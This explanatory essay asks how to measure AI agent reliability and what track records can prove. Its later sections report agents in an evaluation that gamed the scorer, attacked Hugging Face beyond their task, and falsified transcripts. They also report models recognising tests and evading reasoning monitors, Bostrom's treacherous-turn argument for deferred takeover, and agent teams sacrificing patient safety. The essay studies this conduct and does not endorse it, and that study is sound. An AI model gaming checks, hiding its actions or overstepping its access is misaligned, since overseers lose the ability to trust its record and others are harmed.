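*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the most detailed study of agent reliability covered here. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long set reliability standards, and splits them into twelve measurements.

| Dimension | Question | How the researchers tested it |
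|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | They ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | They asked it to rate its confidence after each task |
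| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model reviewed the record of each run |

The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

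Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions hurt the performance of some, particularly on GAIA.

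Newer models were much better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the most recent were worse. If an agent reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

The way Rabanser and colleagues score consistency may partly explain the poor results. For a task that an agent completes with success rate $p$, the score is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a better model raises the success rate on a hard task from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.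 Smaller models could also score well because they fail more consistently.

This scoring method is useful for checking whether failures are predictable, but it would be a bad requirement for superintelligence because a system could meet it by always failing. The pass^k score avoids this problem. There is also no obvious reason for a definition to require the same sequence of actions every time. Rabanser and colleagues say variety can be useful, for example in brainstorming.

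Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability makes models reliable only as accuracy approaches 100%, which current agents are far from reaching. This is their reply to a common objection to measuring reliability separately, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. The objection has more force for a superintelligence, at least on tasks it almost never gets wrong. But a system could solve only half of the problems that defeat every human expert and still be superhuman at them, and its users would want to know which problems it had solved.

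The study used one scaffold for each benchmark and predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than that today's best agents are unreliable.

### Finding mistakes through contradictions

Repeating a task shows whether a system succeeds consistently only if someone can recognise success. Where nobody knows the right answer, evaluators can look for contradictions instead. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea for systems that may know more than their examiners, adapting it from a method for testing software.

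A consistency check uses a rule that connects the right answers to several questions, even if nobody knows what those answers are. For example, Argentina can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. Formally, a check has a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ that must then hold between their correct answers. A system $f$ is consistent with the rule if, for all questions $x_1, x_2, \ldots$:

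$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

A contradiction can also show the minimum size of a mistake. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%. Whatever the right probability is, at least one forecast must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from -1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When a player has only one legal move, making that move shouldn't change the rating. Rotating the board shouldn't change it either if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

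Leela was consistent most of the time. Its ratings differed by more than 0.5 on only 0.09% of 200,000 rotated or mirrored boards and 0.01% of 400,000 forced moves. But in one position from a master-level game, it put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to target bad positions found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling.

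The chess engine Leela is clearly superhuman, yet it still contradicts itself. A definition of superintelligence that allowed no contradictions would therefore be too strict. A workable definition would have to limit how often they occur and how serious they are.

The forecasting experiment used 380 questions about events that hadn't happened yet. The researchers checked whether the probabilities of opposite events added up to 100%, whether forecasts stayed the same when a question was reworded, and whether forecasts of quantities such as world records moved only in the possible direction. They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, under which the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. The table gives the share of tests in which a contradiction scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

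| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite events | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Possible direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much better on the three simpler checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the serious contradictions on reworded questions. Both models are now very old, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but they suggest that harder checks can keep exposing mistakes after a system has learned to pass easier ones.

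In the legal experiments, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. Another model predicted whether court cases involved human rights violations. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

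*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) later refined the scoring. It measures contradictions by how much money a gambler could make from them without risk. Suppose a forecaster treats 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A gambler who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20, pays out $1 whatever the weather, and keeps 20 cents. The paper models a market whose prices move as people trade, which reduces the guaranteed profit here to about 4 cents. A forecaster fails a check if the profit is at least 1 cent. The measure is stricter for probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where a difference of a few points matters more.

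*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a similar idea to offers that pair an item with a price. If a model attached one stable dollar value to each item, that value minus the price should explain the model's judgements of different offers. The paper concludes that the judgements aren't self-consistent.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a system is right, because they test only how its answers relate to each other, and false answers can relate to each other in the same way as true ones. A program that answered 50% to every question about the probability of an event would pass the checks for opposite events, rewording and Bayes' rule without any information about the world. More sophisticated systems can have the same problem, just as a map that places every town one kilometre too far north still shows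 the correct distances between them.

Developers could also train a system to pass the known checks. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version by prompting GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious contradictions between opposite events fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improvement on one check is therefore weak evidence of improvement on others, and evaluators should keep some checks secret.

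Consistency checks are still useful in fields like public policy, where evaluators have few other tests. A contradiction is firm evidence of a mistake, and a thorough search that finds none is some evidence that the system's answers are correct.

### Changes of context and pressure

A system that answers reworded questions consistently may still act differently when its task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The models made more than 1.2 million choices. Changing the writing task affected these choices far more than rewording the prompt did.

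One experiment measured how many lives in one region a model treated as equal to one life in another. Changing the task shifted these exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated two lives in one region as equal to one in another might therefore treat about five as equal to one when given a different writing task. Broad priorities were more stable, and most of the changes were within categories.

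Some of this variation is reasonable. A model drafting a video script is writing on the user's behalf, and a good ghostwriter doesn't give every client the same opinions. But the models also ranked countries by life expectancy and democracy, and those rankings shouldn't depend on what someone is writing. On these more factual questions, 31% of the comparisons between tasks showed a statistically significant change, compared with 40% for matters of taste such as which country has "better vibes".

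Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its country rankings most often, in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the small Llama-3.1-8B changed them least, in 15. More capable models may be better at noticing context and adapting to it. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if they are better at this, requiring identical behaviour everywhere would penalise a skill people want. A sensible definition would list what must stay the same, such as factual claims and safety rules, and let the rest vary.

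Consistency under pressure is harder to measure because the result depends on the attacker. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, but the chess experiment gives some idea of how much they could matter. The same program appeared up to nine times worse when an algorithm searched for its mistakes. Anyone who claims that a system is consistent under pressure should therefore report who applied the pressure and for how long.

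### Whether errors become less random

Many arguments about superintelligence assume that more capable systems will also be more coherent, meaning that their actions will fit together better. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested part of this assumption by looking at how models fail. They split error into two parts and defined error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

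$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A system that always outputs 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 100 and an error-incoherence of 1. Both have the same total error. The paper compares bias to a machine that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance to an industrial accident.

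The group tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To rule that out, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer ones had more random errors, although both groups were about equally accurate. Another possible explanation is that long arguments can make more of a question's wrong answers seem plausible than short ones can. The pattern would then come partly from the questions rather than the models.

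On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as random or slightly more so. The group also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

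Averaging $E$ answers reduces the variance to $1/E$ of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged. If a system has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, averaging four answers cuts its error from 4 to 1.75 and its error-incoherence from 75% to 43%. Averaging works well for exam questions, but it is rarely possible for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't go back and try the same action again.

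The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. By this measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a model that hardly ever makes a mistake is almost completely incoherent if its variance is tiny and its bias even tinier. The post also objects that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or rose with model size.

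These objections are largely right about the measure. Error-incoherence can rise even as a system becomes more dependable. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 30, and a new one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the new model's answers vary far less.

One author conceded in reply that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the work's relevance to safety, arguing that a powerful model whose remaining errors are mostly random is less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal every time it runs. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a model that developers have accidentally trained to pursue a bad goal. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the link between intelligence and error-incoherence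 as inconsistent and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

### Whether preferences become more coherent

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' stated preferences are coherent by giving 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asking which they preferred. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

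The researchers also tested whether a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome $x$ an average value $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which represents how much the value fluctuates between choices. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, compared with how much both values fluctuate:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}} \qquad\qquad \text{chance of choosing } x = \Phi(z)$$

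Here $\Phi$ is a curve that turns $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when the averages are equal. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that larger models rank a fixed list of outcomes more consistently, but it doesn't show that they would rank slightly different outcomes the same way. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by writing better and worse versions of outcomes from the same list. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative.

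One test used 100 sets of seven versions of a statement, ordered from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

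Reasoning helped every model, but size didn't help consistently, since the middle-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. The test is strict because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. A little noise is more likely to reverse a choice between neighbouring versions on a ladder than between two outcomes picked at random from a varied list, which are often much further apart in value.

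Both studies can therefore be right. Larger models seem to have steadier broad priorities, but their finer judgements are still unreliable. Any claim about whether coherence grows with ability needs to specify how coherence is measured.

Even a perfectly coherent set of stated preferences might not guide what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, with a single scale of value predicting 94% of new choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They then compared the entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with those written for outcomes it ranked low.

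Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of doing better, since judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged the models to make a strong effort.

A model might have ignored the incentives because it didn't believe in the sponsor, or because it was already trying to write well for the user. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that models have no aims of their own, but it does show that consistent answers to "which would you prefer?" are poor evidence that a system is working towards what it says it prefers. To show that a system pursues one stable aim, evaluators would need to observe what it works towards over many tasks, including some where nobody has told it what to aim for.

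## What a record of operation can prove

A track record is the history of a system's successes and failures in real use. Suppose a hospital's booking agent has arranged 3,000 operations without a serious mistake. This doesn't prove it never makes them, because an agent that averaged one serious mistake per 10,000 bookings would have the same clean record about three times in four. A clean record can only rule out failure rates high enough that a failure would almost certainly have happened by now.

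### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance of failure on each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The second line uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, evaluators need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for once in a million they need about 3 million.

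If the system fails once during the test, evaluators have to count the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none, and the requirement rises:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4.7}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time for the clean record at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 7 hours |
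| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 8,200 years |

Evaluators should decide how many failures to allow before testing starts. Suppose they plan to require 3,000 trials without a failure, but let a developer whose system fails once continue to 4,700 trials and pass if it doesn't fail again. A system that fails an average of once in 1,000 tasks would then pass 7.7% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. Advertising creates a similar problem. If 100 companies each tested such a system, about five would complete 3,000 trials without a failure, and the public would hear only about those results.

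Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate how often an unseen side effect occurs. This happens when researchers use the upper bound as an estimate. A trial of 1,500 patients can't lower the bound below 1 in 500, even if the drug never causes the side effect.

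AI has one big advantage over drugs here because its owner can run many copies at once. A popular model might complete three million short tasks in less than a day. A record of long tasks is harder to build. If each project takes a month, one copy would need 250 years to complete 3,000 projects, and 3,000 copies would need a month. Somebody would also have to check every result.

### Cars and aircraft

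Engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed defining superintelligence partly by its track record. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

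Measuring the death rate is much harder than bounding it. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The task gets harder as the cars get safer, because there are fewer failures to count. The same problem arises whenever a record is used to prove that a machine is far safer than people at something people already do safely.

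In a mailing-list reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) sensibly suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so about a million miles would be enough, and driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone. The argument works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. For AI, the equivalent would be counting small mistakes and near misses. But nobody knows how the rate of small mistakes relates to the rate of disasters in a system that could cause one, and the two could have quite different causes.

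Aircraft software has to meet much stricter requirements than cars do. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

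Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft standard. The last bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Software that makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly is an exception. At one input a day instead of ten a second, with each test still taking a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. This could help with an AI that makes one important decision a day, as long as a simulation can reproduce the decision and someone can tell whether the answer was right, though neither is likely for the hardest decisions.

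Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is:

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

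After one year without failure, a system has an even chance of running another year without failure, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running ten more. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours needs either a record of a billion such hours or strong reasons from other sources to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

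The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the limit on what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence. It rejects a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a claim beyond some fixed number. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, it says, but doubts remain about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. This applies even more to AI than to aircraft, since running a few million more trials is now relatively easy.

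### Whether it is still the same system

The number $n$ in the formula counts trials of one system, but AI products change often. If a company replaces the model behind its agent every three weeks and the agent completes 100 tasks a day, each version completes only 2,100 tasks. That is too few to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even if the product has run for years without a failure.

A company could reply that the new version is similar to the old one. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for ordinary software and found that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They also calculated how much confidence a developer's past successes should give an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge. If all $n$ earlier products succeeded, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight safe models in a row would justify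 90% confidence in the ninth, which is far less than a hospital or a nuclear plant would need.

Repairs also limit what a record of operation can prove. When a developer fixes a fault, the earlier trials are evidence only about the old version of the program. Most fixes are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one can do unlimited damage, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time. A developer who fixes the fault behind every failure therefore has to start collecting evidence again each time.

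Behaviour can depend as much on a model's scaffold, the software and instructions it runs with, as on the model itself. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the computers around it. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. A clean record in ChatGPT is therefore poor evidence about the same model in a different scaffold, where it might misbehave a hundred times as often.

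An agent that keeps notes from every job also isn't quite the same system on its 3,000th job as on its first, even if its model hasn't changed. This is the practical reason for Solen's requirement that evaluators be able to trace behaviour to one continuing entity. A record should list the model, scaffold and memory it covers, and evaluators should start a new count when any of them changes substantially. They could still give the old record some credit, but they would need evidence of how well earlier records had predicted the behaviour of later versions.

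### Different work and shared mistakes

A record also depends on the mix of cases the system handled. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, so its reliability is always relative to a particular environment. Suppose a hospital agent has handled 3,000 cases without a failure, and 1% of them were emergencies. Its overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it has handled only 30 emergencies, so its failure rate in emergencies could be nearly 10%. If an epidemic made half of all cases emergencies, the agent could start failing on one case in 20 without having changed.

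The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If 30 customers each gave an agent 100 tasks so similar that it could do either all of them or none, 3,000 successes would provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 10%.

Using different programs as a safeguard helps less than one would hope. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder. Copies of a single AI model have even more in common, so a million copies can make the same mistake at the same time.

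### From one agent to many

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, so it matters whether one agent's record also applies to several copies working together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on this question. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

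The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal, which meant an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

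Teams usually sacrificed more safety than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On their own, these results might suggest that more capable models make worse teams.

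The pattern was different on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles, with one goal of avoiding misinformation and another of attracting views. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So neither a model's record when working alone nor its team's record on one task reliably predicted how its team would do on another.

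Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Programmers in a team often finished their own part without testing whether the whole program was safe. When they did see harm, they were less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Across the models, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

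That analysis is correlational, but an experiment supports it. When one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote a safety specification, the sepsis teams returned to about the single agent's level. A group chat helped only some teams, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The study covers only one company's models and tasks with a built-in conflict, so it doesn't show how large the gap is elsewhere. Even so, a single agent's clean record shouldn't count as equally strong evidence that a team is safe.

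### Failures that nobody notices

The formula assumes that evaluators see every failure. If they notice only a fraction $d$ of failures, a clean record gives a weaker bound:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{dn}$$

If evaluators run 3,000 trials and notice no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 500 if they notice half of all failures, and 1 in 100 if they notice one in ten. If they can't notice a certain kind of failure at all, they can't learn anything about it by running more trials.

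*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two things when a trial reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Companies that advertise a clean record usually report how many cases it covers and over what period, but not how thoroughly they looked for harm. For AI, thoroughness is often harder to establish, because mistakes in a long legal analysis or a security review can stay hidden for years, and fewer people can find them as systems get better.

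### The treacherous turn

All of this treats failures as accidents. A system might also behave well because it expects someone to check, much as a system might deliberately underperform on a test. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that this could make a clean record worthless, and calls the result the treacherous turn. It has five premises:

1. The system has a final goal that its operators would reject if they understood it.
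2. It is capable enough to predict that they would retrain it or shut it down if its behaviour revealed the goal.
3. It plans far enough ahead to prefer waiting over an early attempt that would fail.
4. At some later point it becomes strong enough, or has enough freedom, that its operators can't stop it.
5. It can tell roughly when it has reached that point.

If the first three are true, the system behaves well while it is weak. If the last two are also true, it later stops behaving well without warning. Until then, its record looks the same as that of a system with good goals.

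Bayes' rule shows why more trials don't help detect a waiting system. Suppose an evaluator initially assigns a 90% chance that a system is safe and never fails, a 9% chance that it is faulty and fails once in 1,000 trials on average, and a 1% chance that it is waiting. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 0.5%. The chance that it is waiting rises slightly, to 1.1%, because a waiting system would pass every trial.

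Bostrom also describes how a good record could mislead a society. In his scenario, early machines cause accidents through poor judgement, smarter ones cause fewer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Their evidence all fits that conclusion, but it comes only from machines too weak to overpower humans.

The turn doesn't require deceit. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to be useful. Once it is capable enough, it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain work better. Its goal never changed and it hid nothing, but it had been useful only because that was the best option it had at the time.

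The second premise already seems plausible for current models, which can easily explain that a company would retrain a model that misbehaved. The first and third are more doubtful because they require a stable aim that guides action over long periods. Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better when working toward outcomes they said they preferred. But the test was small and used mostly harmless tasks, and later systems may be different.

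The fifth premise is where the argument is most vulnerable, I'd say, if systems are deployed in large numbers.

A system that overestimates its strength will act too early, fail, and leave an incident in the record. A company may also run a million copies of the same model, and the goal stays hidden only if every copy keeps waiting. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the goal, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. So a bad goal shared by many copies will probably show up in some copy's behaviour, although somebody has to notice it and understand what it means.

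### Signs that models recognise tests

A system can behave differently under observation simply because it has learned that tests and real use call for different behaviour, as some drivers learn where the speed cameras are. This doesn't require an elaborate plan. More evidence of this kind has appeared in 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

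*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo, a safety laboratory, warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

Together, these two findings make it unsafe to assume that a model's record in tests describes its conduct outside them. They also give some support to Bostrom's second premise, since a model that thinks about the effects of training can see a reason to act with those effects in mind. But neither finding shows that a model is waiting for a chance to act against people. GLM-5.3 apparently meant well, and a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

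### Watching without warning and looking inside

A company could instead observe real use without announcing it. Suppose it secretly reviews a random 1% of 300,000 tasks and finds no misconduct. The bound of 1 in 1,000 from those 3,000 clean trials also covers the unreviewed tasks, because the system couldn't tell which ones the reviewers would pick. This improves on a staged test, and it works against any system that misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is looking.

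Random review doesn't work against a system that is waiting for an opportunity, because such a system behaves well in every ordinary task until then, reviewed or not. Evaluators could stage the opportunity, but that would be a test, which the system might recognise. Random review also loses value if a model assumes that someone is always watching, since its record would then cover only its behaviour under that assumption.

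Researchers could instead look for evidence in the activity of the model's network. A reliable sign that a model was hiding an aim would count even if its behaviour had been perfect for years. But researchers would have to validate any detector of hidden aims, and the rule of three applies to that test too. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 hidden aims, they would have to try it on about 300 models that have them, and it would have to catch every one. They would probably have to create those models deliberately, and a planted aim may look different from one that arose by accident. The detector would also miss Bostrom's well-meaning machine with the electrodes, because that machine isn't hiding an aim.

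Reported incidents are a third source of evidence. If systems often misbehave clumsily and in the open, people get warnings before any system is capable enough to succeed. The largest incident so far provided such a warning, but people took a long time to recognise it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had improvised, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

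Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work. They didn't rely on it, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, and the simple cheat would apparently have succeeded.

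The agents therefore chose their actions according to what they thought someone would check, whereas relying on a track record means assuming they don't. They also worked on falsifying the record. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the agent had made one action look like another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

This was still not a treacherous turn. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything, and they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. In the cases METR saw, when they considered altering transcripts, their stated reasons always concerned the automated scorer and never people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*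 (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a malicious software change with a misleading description as typical of the worst cases.

The timeline shows how long a record can look clean. According to OpenAI, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. In early July, OpenAI found that someone had taken control of the software repository the agents used. It made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, the day before the attack began.

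Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on July 20, a week after the attack had ended. If someone had asked OpenAI on July 15 how often its agents had broken into another company, it could truthfully have said that it knew of no such case.

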